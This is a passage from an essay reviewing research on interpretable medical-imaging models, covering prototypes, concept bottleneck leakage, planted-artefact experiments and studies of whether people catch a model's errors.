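Some of the prototypes clearly didn't represent anatomy. One that counted towards ankle fracture represented casts and splints. Films with casts come from follow-up visits, which the researchers had meant to exclude, so the prototype revealed a mistake in assembling the collection. Another prototype, from the first stage of training on hip films, matched text in the upper-right corner of a few images. The paper treats this as a data-quality problem and doesn't report that it influenced the diagnosis. In the bone model, however, rotated text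 counted towards "normal".

These findings count in favour of interpretable models, because nobody had added the casts or text as a test. They are also easy cases, because anyone can tell a cast or a letter from bone. Nauta and colleagues did not measure how much the accuracy of the ankle or bone model depended on the casts or text.

Most of the bone model's prototypes for "abnormal" showed metal, such as plates, screws and shoulder prostheses. This is legitimate evidence in this collection, where "abnormal" covers hardware as well as fractures and joint disease. One metal prototype revealed a labelling error in a film marked normal despite hardware in the hand. If the model were used to detect new fractures, however, the metal would be a shortcut, because surgeons insert it after a fracture has been diagnosed. The prototypes would look the same either way, so a reader can judge them only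 by knowing what the label means and how the hospital will use the model.

A trauma surgeon helped compare the hip and ankle prototypes with medical knowledge, and most of them made sense. One ankle prototype consistently located a common type of fracture of the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, although the training labels indicated only whether a fracture was present. A few prototypes with small weights matched soft tissue at the top of the foot, which had no obvious medical relevance.

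The most important hip prototype was harder to judge. It matched the joint between the head of the thigh bone and its socket, but the fracture was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in these patches could be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age, as hip fractures do. The second most important prototype sometimes lay on the fracture and sometimes below it. Even with a surgeon's help, the researchers could not tell whether this prototype was a shortcut, although the model was accurate, and they say that only further work could settle the question.

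### Disabling unwanted prototypes

The skin collection has a well-known fault. Half of the photographs of benign lesions include an elliptical colour-calibration chart, but none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. The chart alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.75.

Nauta and colleagues used outlines of the charts from earlier research to find prototypes that matched them. They counted a prototype as chart-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped a chart. Of the model's 119 prototypes (the paper elsewhere gives the total as 113), 43 met this threshold. They then set the weights of these prototypes to zero and compared the altered model with the original, including on malignant images with a chart pasted in.

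| Test images | Correct, original model | Correct, chart prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All original images | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with chart | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, no chart | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, no chart | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, chart pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Pasting a chart into the images made the original model misclassify nine in ten malignant lesions as benign. Disabling the prototypes corrected most of these errors but lowered accuracy on the original test set by 0.6 percentage points, so someone comparing the two versions by that accuracy alone would have kept the faulty one.

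Disabling the chart prototypes slightly lowered the model's accuracy on benign lesions photographed without a chart, which suggests that some of those prototypes also matched something useful. The altered model still got 99.9% of benign lesions right when the photograph had a chart, compared with 93.8% when it didn't. The photographs with charts may show easier lesions, or they may share some other trace of their origin that the remaining prototypes can still use.

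Nauta and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone would not have revealed the shortcut, and present this as a reason to use interpretable models. The skin results only weakly support that argument. The researchers chose this collection because they knew about the charts, and the images with pasted charts came from their earlier work on skin cancer models. The pasting test, which gave the most striking result, also works on black-box models.

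Reading a model's parts can also expose similar artefacts in a black box. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a post-hoc method that matches a network's internal units to named concepts. In a melanoma classifier, the method found units for blue plasters and red skin that counted strongly towards "other", and a unit for a measurement scale that counted slightly more towards melanoma, much like the ruler in the invented score. Here too, the list of concepts included artefacts that earlier researchers had reported.

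The hip X-rays are better evidence that inspecting an interpretable model can reveal a confounder. Nauta and colleagues inspected the prototypes and noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards fracture appeared only in one view of the hip. Staff take this view in the emergency room when patients can't move, but not at routine outpatient examinations. These patients often have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture.

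When the researchers disabled these prototypes, the model scored about half of the films taken in that view zero. It had evidently been classifying those films as fractures from the view alone. Abstaining is safer than guessing from the view, but it leaves the doctor without an answer for patients who are especially likely to have a fracture. The paper does not report the altered hip model's overall accuracy.

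As with asthma and pneumonia, finding the shortcut required knowing the hospital's routine. Some patches included the edge of a bed, but others showed only a hip from an unusual angle. A doctor who didn't know when staff take that view could easily have accepted those patches as anatomy. The shortcut might also go undetected in external validation, since other hospitals presumably have to X-ray immobile patients differently too.

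A more recent tool, described in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), lets users remove prototypes and adjusts the other weights. It keeps the network and its prototypes fixed and searches every set of weights that fits the training data nearly as well as the best one. When a user rejects a prototype, the tool finds a set that gives that prototype no weight, or reports that none exists.

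The researchers tried this on a ProtoPNet trained to sort skin lesions into seven categories. Ten of its 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program displayed a warning against removing the tenth, which also looked confounded. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

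Donnelly and colleagues count the warning as an advantage because it prevents changes that the data contradict. But if the tenth prototype really was confounded, the data would contradict its removal because of the confounding. The 12.5-point drop would then measure how much of the model's accuracy came from the confounder, and a test on images from the same collection can't distinguish this from the loss of a genuine sign. The people who judged the prototypes were also not medical experts.

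Adjusting the weights carries another risk. In one of the paper's examples, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If both prototypes respond to the same confounder, the model could keep using that confounder through the remaining one, as the haze model did after its developers deleted the X-ray machine from it.

### Steering a mammography model with radiologists' markings

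Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning irrelevant patches. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) present the mammography model that Grote discusses, which they developed because they could see that an ordinary part-prototype model had learned such patches. They had trained that earlier model, a ProtoPNet, to classify the margins of breast masses. A margin can be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with fine lines radiating from it, a common sign of cancer). The ProtoPNet was accurate on validation images, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue.

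To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. For other training images, the researchers had only a rectangle around the mass. During training, they added a penalty to the usual measure of error:

penalty = response of the correct margin type's prototypes outside the marked area + response of all other prototypes anywhere in the image

The model is therefore penalized if a "spiculated" prototype responds to healthy tissue beside a spiculated mass or to any part of a circumscribed mass.

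Barnett and colleagues measured the effect by taking the 5% of the image that most strongly activated a prototype and calculating how much of that area was relevant. With IAIA-BL, 94% of that area lay within the mass, compared with 51% for the ordinary ProtoPNet. When only the radiologist's marks on the margin counted as relevant, the figures were 41% and 24%. The AUC for margin type was 0.951 for IAIA-BL, 0.911 for ProtoPNet and 0.947 for a black-box network.

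The markings clearly moved the responses towards the mass, but the measure tests exactly what the penalty trained the model to do, so it doesn't show that the model depends less on a confounder. The test set had 78 images, all from the same hospital system as the training images, and Barnett and colleagues leave testing the method on data with known confounders to future work.

The model's final step converts the three margin scores into a score for cancer:

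cancer score = 6 × spiculated − 16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct

The model learns to score margins from a radiologist's labels, without the biopsy results. This gives some protection, because a scanner trace that predicts cancer can affect the scores only if it also predicts the type of margin. It may well predict both, since spiculated masses are more often malignant.

For cancer itself, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted black-box network. With only 75 test images, this difference could be due to chance. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted network may infer the patient's age from the density of the surrounding breast tissue. If so, part of its advantage would come from information they had discouraged their own model from using.

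An earlier experiment shows how hard it is to tell which surroundings are irrelevant. On a public collection of mammograms, the AUC for spiculated margins was 0.80 when the image included a border of tissue around the mass and 0.64 when it didn't. Barnett and colleagues think the tighter crop may have cut off information about the margin, but losing confounding information in the border would produce the same drop.

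Even a response entirely within the mass can depend on how the image was taken, because a small patch can be enough to identify the scanner. Markings direct the model to a region, but they can't separate the scanner's traces from the tissue there.

### What a patch does not show

A reader cannot trace an artefact to a particular patch if it is spread over the whole image. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) discuss this limit in *MedicalPatchNet*, for a model without prototypes. MedicalPatchNet cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares and scores each one independently. It averages the 64 scores to get the log-odds of the finding, and a coloured map shows how much each square contributed.

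Suppose one manufacturer's image processing adds 0.5 to the score of every square. The average also rises by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of disease by 1.65. On the map, every square becomes slightly redder and none stands out. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that their maps cannot isolate the source of such a bias, and that a map shows where the evidence is but not what in the square counts as evidence.

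The maps work better for a local artefact. In one film that the model wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, the map traced a chest tube. Because the prediction is made up of the squares' scores, the squares over the tube did push the prediction towards pneumothorax. But three heat-map methods applied to an ordinary network also highlighted the tube, so a radiologist would not have needed the interpretable design to spot it. This is also only one film, and every radiologist is familiar with chest tubes.

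A prototype in PIP-Net or ProtoPNet is less tightly tied to the displayed patch. The deep network computes the numbers for each cell from a wider area of the image, so information from outside the patch can affect the match. Even compressing the image can change how strongly a prototype responds. A reader who judges two patches of lung to be alike has therefore not checked everything that made them match.

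Results from tuberculosis X-rays suggest that a model can classify images accurately even when its strongest response usually falls outside the visible disease. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, trained several models to sort chest X-rays into healthy, tuberculosis and other illness. They scored the models by macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms, averages over the three classes and has a maximum of 1. PIP-Net scored 0.964 and a concept bottleneck model 0.978. But on X-rays of active tuberculosis with marked lesions, each model's strongest response fell inside a marked lesion only about 5% of the time.

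PIP-Net's strongest evidence usually lay outside the marked lesions, which a clinician who saw only its accuracy would not know. This is a warning sign of a shortcut but not proof, because tuberculosis can alter the lung outside the marked area, the models located their responses on a coarse 7 by 7 grid, and the results varied considerably between training runs. The researchers' own model placed its strongest response inside a lesion in about 12% of cases, but its macro-F1 was only 0.845.

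Part-prototype models aren't always accurate enough to be worth inspecting. Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and PIP-Net to detect 14 findings in a large collection of chest X-rays, using the original developers' default settings. ProtoPNet performed close to chance, and PIP-Net made meaningful predictions for only a few of the findings. PIP-Net did better in the Dutch study, which used simpler yes-or-no questions.

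Concept bottleneck models explain a diagnosis with named concepts instead of image patches, which brings a different problem. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines models that diagnose skin disease from concepts such as "plaque". People label these concepts from photographs, and some signs, such as redness, are harder to see on dark skin. If annotators miss a sign more often in one group of patients, the model learns to miss it in that group too, and the study found that it did so on new images. The displayed concepts still faithfully describe how the model reached its diagnosis, but they leave out the missed sign. Programs that search for labelling errors may not catch the pattern, because they typically flag a label when a trained model's prediction differs from it, and a model trained on these labels may have learned the same errors.

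## Experiments with artefacts planted in the images

With ordinary patient images, researchers can rarely prove what a model relies on. A prototype that lies beside a fracture may be a shortcut or a sign of ageing bone, and there is no known answer to check it against. Researchers can create a known answer by planting an artefact. They add a mark to a known share of the diseased images, train a model on them and confirm that the mark changes its predictions. They can then score whether the model's explanation shows the mark.

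### Enlarged hearts and hospital tags

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, applied this design to both black-box and interpretable models. They trained the models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They imitated three artefacts that can occur in real films: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the light path can cause, and a slanting edge that hides part of the bottom of the image.

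They added one type of artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the films with an enlarged heart and left the other films untouched. The test films had the artefact in the same proportion, as they would in an ordinary internal test. A model that detected only the artefact would therefore have

AUC = 0.5 + (share of diseased films with the artefact) ÷ 2

because a marked film always outranks an unmarked healthy one, and unmarked films tie. This gives 0.60 at 20% contamination, 0.75 at 50%, 0.90 at 80% and 1 at 100%.

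Sun and colleagues trained a standard black-box network (ResNet50) and an inherently interpretable model (Attri-Net). The AUC of both rose steadily as more of the diseased films contained the artefact, and almost reached 1 when all of them did. Someone choosing among these models by AUC would have picked the one with the worst shortcut.

### How Attri-Net works

Attri-Net makes its diagnosis from a map of what would have to change for the disease to disappear from the image. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe the steps. A deep network, the generator, produces a map the same size as the X-ray, and adding the two together gives an altered X-ray:

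altered image = original image + map

During training, a second network learns to distinguish the altered images from real ones without the disease, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies as real. A penalty on large changes keeps the map sparse. The map therefore contains substantial changes for a film with an enlarged heart and hardly any for a film without one.

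The final step is a logistic regression on the map. The map measures 320 by 320 pixels, and the model averages it over blocks of 32 by 32, which leaves 100 numbers. It then calculates

log-odds of disease = sum of (weight × block average) over the 100 blocks

Multiplying the map by the weights shows how much each area contributed to the diagnosis.

This design should reveal a hospital tag. If many films with an enlarged heart have a tag and no other films do, the generator must erase the tag to make an altered film pass as disease-free, so the tag appears in the map.

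As with part-prototype models, however, only the last step is simple, and a reader of the map cannot see how the generator computed each pixel's value.

### Scoring the explanations

Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net's maps with five post-hoc methods applied to the ResNet50. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the pixels or in the network's internal features. LIME and SHAP alter parts of the image and fit a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Gifsplanation generates a version of the image with the opposite diagnosis and shows how the two images differ.

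Their main measure was

confounder sensitivity = artefact pixels among the 10% most highlighted pixels ÷ all artefact pixels

Suppose a tag covers 1,000 pixels of a 100,000-pixel film, and 750 of them are among the 10,000 most highlighted pixels. The sensitivity is 0.75. If the map were unrelated to the tag, about 100 of the tag's pixels would be among those 10,000 by chance, for a sensitivity of 0.1.

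The second measure was the correlation between the explanations of the same film with and without the artefact. If the artefact changes the prediction, the explanation should change too, so a low correlation is better. For both measures, the researchers used up to 100 films whose predicted class changed when they added the artefact, which ensured that the model had relied on it. At 100% contamination, some results are missing because no film met this condition.

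Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP was extremely good at finding tags but struggled with the bright lines. It highlights whole segments of an image, and one segment can cover a small tag more easily than a long, thin line. In the paper's examples, only Attri-Net's maps showed the lines in a form that a person could interpret. The gradient methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had a similar sensitivity whether or not the training films had contained the artefact, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that the model used it.

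This is some of the most direct evidence for Rudin's position, and Sun and colleagues present it that way. But they tested only one interpretable model, which they had helped design. They excluded another, CoDA-Net, because it needed lengthy tuning for each experiment. SHAP also did nearly as well on a black box, so the results don't establish that a hospital needs an interpretable model to find a tag. Sun and colleagues call the small number of techniques a major limitation. They also say that experiments with people would be the ultimate test, since no person had to find the artefacts in this experiment.

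The main measure also works only for artefacts confined to part of the image. If a scanner brightens the whole film, every pixel is an artefact pixel, so the 10% most highlighted pixels always contain exactly 10% of the artefact pixels. The sensitivity is then 0.1 no matter how good the explanation is.

### A map of the whole model

Someone who inspects explanations one patient at a time might never come across a film with the artefact. Attri-Net also learns a class centre for each diagnosis, which is an average of the maps for all the training films with that diagnosis. Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether a class centre would reveal a shortcut. They printed "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the CheXpert films with an enlarged heart and trained Attri-Net on them.

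The text was legible in the class centre for an enlarged heart, with a confounder sensitivity of 0.747. It was also faintly visible in the class centre for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had not used oedema to choose which films received the text. They suggest this happened because the two conditions tend to occur together. A developer who looked at the class centre for an enlarged heart before releasing the model would probably have noticed the fault, even without suspecting it.

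The researchers then retrained the model with an extra penalty:

penalty = 1 − (size of the map inside an allowed area ÷ size of the whole map)

The researchers drew the allowed area over the centre of the film, away from the text. The sensitivity fell to 0.002, and the text disappeared from the class centre. They took this as a sign that the model depended less on the text, but the evidence comes from the map. The generator still receives the whole film, so it could in principle detect the text in the corner and change the map over the heart in response. Comparing diagnoses with and without the text would test this directly.

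The researchers also used their knowledge of where the text was to draw the allowed area. For ordinary films, they built the area from radiologists' outlines of disease in other patients. This would exclude most corner tags even if nobody suspected them, but not a line that crosses the heart. On uncontaminated CheXpert films, this guidance lowered the average AUC for five findings from 0.873 to 0.848. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided model may have been using irrelevant features, though their comparison can't rule out that the penalty also removed useful ones.

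Even without a planted artefact, much of what Attri-Net highlights lies outside the areas marked as diseased. On CheXpert X-rays where radiologists had outlined the disease, only 21% of Attri-Net's highlighting fell inside the outlines, close to SHAP's 22%. Guidance raised Attri-Net's figure to 40%. People can spot a tag in such a map because they recognise the letters, but an unfamiliar artefact would look like any other highlighted area.

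### Hand and knee X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion a year before the CheXpert experiment, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They tested only post-hoc methods. Their models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray or identified a dog's breed. The researchers planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class, such as children before puberty.

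To test whether a model relied on the artefact, the researchers took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the artefact and counted how many moved to the contaminated class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal only if fewer than 10% moved for every artefact and every class.

The researchers tested four gradient methods by measuring how similar two heat maps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. For spurious models given hand films with a tag, they compared each method's heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81, so someone who suspected the tag could have confirmed that the model relied on it. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. On knee films, it was 0.47 to 0.76 for the tag and 0.13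 to 0.31 for the blur.

False alarms were common. When the researchers gave tagged hand films to normal models, the heat maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of a model that used only the tag. Clark and colleagues later found the same fault with watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. Guided Backpropagation scored best at finding the tag in spurious models (0.81) but worst for false alarms on hand films (0.61).

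Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged films to inspect. They compared the heat maps of spurious and normal models on such films. For three of the methods, the similarity on hand films was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own standard, so the maps did differ. But a user who has only the spurious model can't make this comparison, and the difference doesn't show that a tag is missing. They conclude that the maps would not reliably alert such a user.

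One concept-based method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any artefact. Another concept-based method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

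Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction helped only when the user chose a test image that contained the artefact. Many of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. A common quality check for these rankings counts how many of the top images belong to the correct class, and this count was higher in spurious models. The check could therefore give a user more confidence in a faulty model.

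### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The study used the dog-breed model because people can judge its images without medical training. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

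| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious model. With a warning, only those who saw the concept test rejected it.

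The explanations did have some effect. Participants who had not been warned gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With heat maps and the concept test, they also rated the spurious model lower than the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer might well release a model that a reviewer rated 3. Clinicians might do better with X-rays than these participants did with pictures of dogs, because clinicians know what belongs in the image, or worse, because X-rays are harder to read.

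### Why the two X-ray studies disagree

The CheXpert study and Adebayo and colleagues differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Calculating confounder sensitivity requires a film that contains the artefact and a list of the artefact's pixels. Adebayo and colleagues also found that explanations could show a visible artefact under those conditions. They are pessimistic mainly because of the case in which the user has neither the film nor the list, which the CheXpert study did not test.

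A high overlap score also doesn't mean that a person would notice the artefact. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.75, the tag's 750 highlighted pixels are only 7.5% of the 10,000 most highlighted. The measure doesn't penalise highlighting elsewhere, since some of it may be correct. Unlike a computer with the list, a person has to decide which of many highlighted areas deserves attention.

The choice of methods explains some of the remaining difference between the studies. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP or any interpretable model, and both studies found fault with gradient methods. An earlier experiment by Adebayo and other colleagues, on pictures of dogs and birds, found that many post-hoc methods could reveal a misleading background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the later result, claiming that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for unknown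 artefacts. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of every type, which could help developers choose one but doesn't show whether a person would find the artefact.

The type of artefact also matters. All three of Sun's artefacts have visible edges. One of Adebayo's three, the blur, has none, and it was the one that explanations missed even when the researchers knew where it was. Exposure, noise and compression also affect images diffusely, and they often differ between hospitals.

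### Prototypes that respond to compression

A part-prototype model's explanation can fail to reveal compression artefacts even when the model relies on them heavily. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 species of bird. They saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files. The compression is barely visible, but it indicates which half of the species a bird belongs to. A medical collection would have the same fault if a cancer centre and a screening clinic saved their images at different compression settings.

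The researchers trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different underlying network. On test photographs compressed in the same pattern as the training photographs, the models were right 80 to 82% of the time. On the original test photographs, accuracy fell to 45 to 50%. If accuracy held steady on the 100 species whose photographs had never been compressed, it must have fallen to between 9 and 18% on the others.

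The explanations gave little sign of this. For a compressed photograph, a model would match a patch of the bird to a prototype that looked similar, which seemed reasonable. When the researchers supplied the same photograph without compression, the similarity score dropped sharply, although a person would see almost no difference between the two versions. Scores for different prototypes dropped by different proportions, so other prototypes often became the best matches and the explanation changed too.

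The formula for similarity helps to explain how an almost invisible change can matter so much. If d is the distance between a patch's list of numbers and the prototype's, then

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score rises steeply as d approaches zero. Ignoring ε, a distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of 3.9, which is close to what Hoffmann and colleagues consider very high, and a distance of 0.5 gives 1.1. If compression contributes to the list of numbers, removing it could move a patch from the first distance to the second without changing anything a person would notice.

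Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the problem by compressing a random half of the photographs during training, regardless of species. Accuracy was then 75 to 77% on the compressed test set and 76 to 78% on the original one. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely stable. The remedy works because compression no longer predicts the species, but developers can apply the remedy only if they already suspect that compression is a problem.

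In a separate experiment, the researchers added noise to the images that was too faint for a person to see but designed to mislead the model. The model could then match a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach and still name the right species. Hospital equipment wouldn't produce noise designed this way, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary confounders. But it shows that a correct diagnosis and a high similarity score don't guarantee a sensible match.

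Hoffmann and colleagues expect such faults to be more serious in medical images, where people can't judge a match as easily as they can tell a stomach from a head. They also suspect that noise from MRI and ultrasound scanners could have the same effect as compression, but they didn't test this. They describe their paper as a call for caution, not a rejection of prototypes. More recently, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) concluded in *Birds look like cars* that the reasoning displayed by prototype networks can be made to mislead, giving users a false sense of security.

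### Concept scores that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models, which take their name from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), may be less protected from artefacts than they seem. Their diagnosis depends only on named concepts, but each concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can encode more than whether the concept is present.

In an invented example, a model estimates the risk of heart failure from one concept, fluid around the lungs, using the formula log-odds = −3 + 6 × fluid score. The model has also learned to raise the fluid score slightly for X-rays taken with a portable machine.

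| Film | Fluid score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, portable machine | 0.95 | 94% |
| Fluid, fixed machine | 0.80 | 86% |
| No fluid, portable machine | 0.20 | 14% |
| No fluid, fixed machine | 0.05 | 6% |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "fluid present", the network classifies fluid correctly every time. Yet for patients with the same fluid status, the portable machine multiplies the odds of heart failure by about 2.5. A doctor who sees a score of 0.95 instead of 0.80 would assume the fluid is easier to see.

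Researchers call this leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured it on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts. The models predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers forced each model to use only one concept, then compared it with a model that received the true value of that concept.

The true value of a single concept predicted arthritis with typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. When the researchers trained the concept step and the final step together, the errors were 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a similar model with all ten concepts. A single concept score can't predict arthritis better than the concept itself unless it contains other information. That information could be legitimate signs of arthritis elsewhere in the knee, a trace of the scanner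 or both, and the experiment does not separate them. In each case, the concept's name no longer describes everything the model uses.

Margeloiu and colleagues found much less leakage when they trained the two steps separately, so that training didn't reward the network for putting information about the diagnosis into the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection without any 4s or 5s. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the true answers couldn't help anyone tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network could tell them apart from the two scores with 69% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Some digits look more like a 4 than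 others do, and the scores preserve such differences in shape.

Another of their experiments shows what can happen when the list of concepts is incomplete. The outcome was positive if at least two of three independent conditions were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Predicting the outcome from the true values of those two alone gives an AUC of 0.875, because the third condition decides the outcome whenever exactly one of them is present. The model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing condition, with an AUC of about 0.75. If the missing condition were the hospital where a patient was treated, the model could use it even though it isn't on the list of concepts.

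Rounding the scores to yes or no can help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the heart-failure example, it would give every patient with fluid the same risk on both machines. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested yes-or-no concepts on artificial data in which the concepts had no relation to the outcome, and accuracy fell from a high level to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together hold a good deal of information about an image. Rounding also can't correct a network that wrongly marks fluid as present more often on portable films.

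*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats leakage as a matter of degree, with the model's reasoning becoming more obscure as leakage increases. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training ensures that a score can predict its concept but doesn't stop the score from encoding other things. They add a penalty for information unrelated to the concept. This penalty could also suppress a scanner trace, but not if the trace helps predict the concept, as the trace would if doctors used the portable machine mostly for patients with fluid.

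*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that attempts to eliminate leakage go too far. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts can lose a lot of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when an expert corrects a concept. He also points out that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list lacks important concepts.

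This is a reasonable defence of leakage as a way to gain accuracy, but it doesn't help a clinician who wants to know whether the extra information comes from the patient or the scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it a legitimate concern that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but sets it aside because shortcuts affect deep networks in general. That means a concept bottleneck model needs the same checks for confounders as a black box.

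## Experiments on whether people notice a model's errors

In most of the experiments with planted artefacts, a computer scored the explanations. To avoid being misled, a clinician would have to notice the artefact among everything else on the screen, realise that the model shouldn't be using it, and overrule the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues tested part of this with their dog-breed models by asking people whether they would recommend a model. Other researchers have given people a model that makes known mistakes and recorded whether the people corrected those mistakes.

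### Pricing flats with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these studies, reports four experiments on property prices. The 3,800 participants were lay people in the United States, not clinicians, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

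Participants estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. The simpler version had two inputs:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The longer version kept these weights and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights (the clear model) and others saw only the prediction (the black box). With two versions of the model, this made four groups, all of which saw the same eight facts about each flat. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which both versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

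The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group with no model. After practising on ten flats, each participant worked through twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The two main measures were

simulation error = size of the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of it

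deviation = size of the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price

Someone with a low simulation error understands how the model calculates, and someone with a low deviation follows its predictions. Following them is sensible for ordinary flats but not when the model is badly wrong.

The last two flats were included because the model would badly misprice them. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The three-bathroom flat, which the researchers invented, measured 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same flat with one bathroom. A participant needed no training to doubt that two extra bathrooms would add $700,000 to the price of such a small flat.

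People who saw the clear two-input model were much better at guessing its predictions. Judging from the paper's test statistics, their average error in guessing was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups' (a standard deviation measures how much participants differ from one another). But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Participants with a model priced ordinary flats better than those without one, and would have done better still by copying its predictions.

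On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the model's weights corrected it less than people who couldn't, the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve and we randomly paired one person from each group, the person who couldn't see the weights would have moved further from the model's price in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% if seeing the weights made no difference.

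The results for the two-bathroom flat were less consistent. It was a real flat with a known price, and participants with clear models made larger errors on it than those with black boxes. But the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction. Participants with no model estimated the flat's price most accurately.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people elsewhere in the country. The results were much the same, but the gap on the three-bathroom flat was larger, at 0.34 standard deviations.

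### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible weights made people worse at catching the mistake. One is information overload, in which the numbers explaining the model distract people from the flat. The other is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. Participants who saw the weights could work out the model's inflated price in advance, and this guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. Participants with a black box tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the guess on their screen was lower.

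The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed what participants had in view. They priced all twelve flats before learning that there was a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

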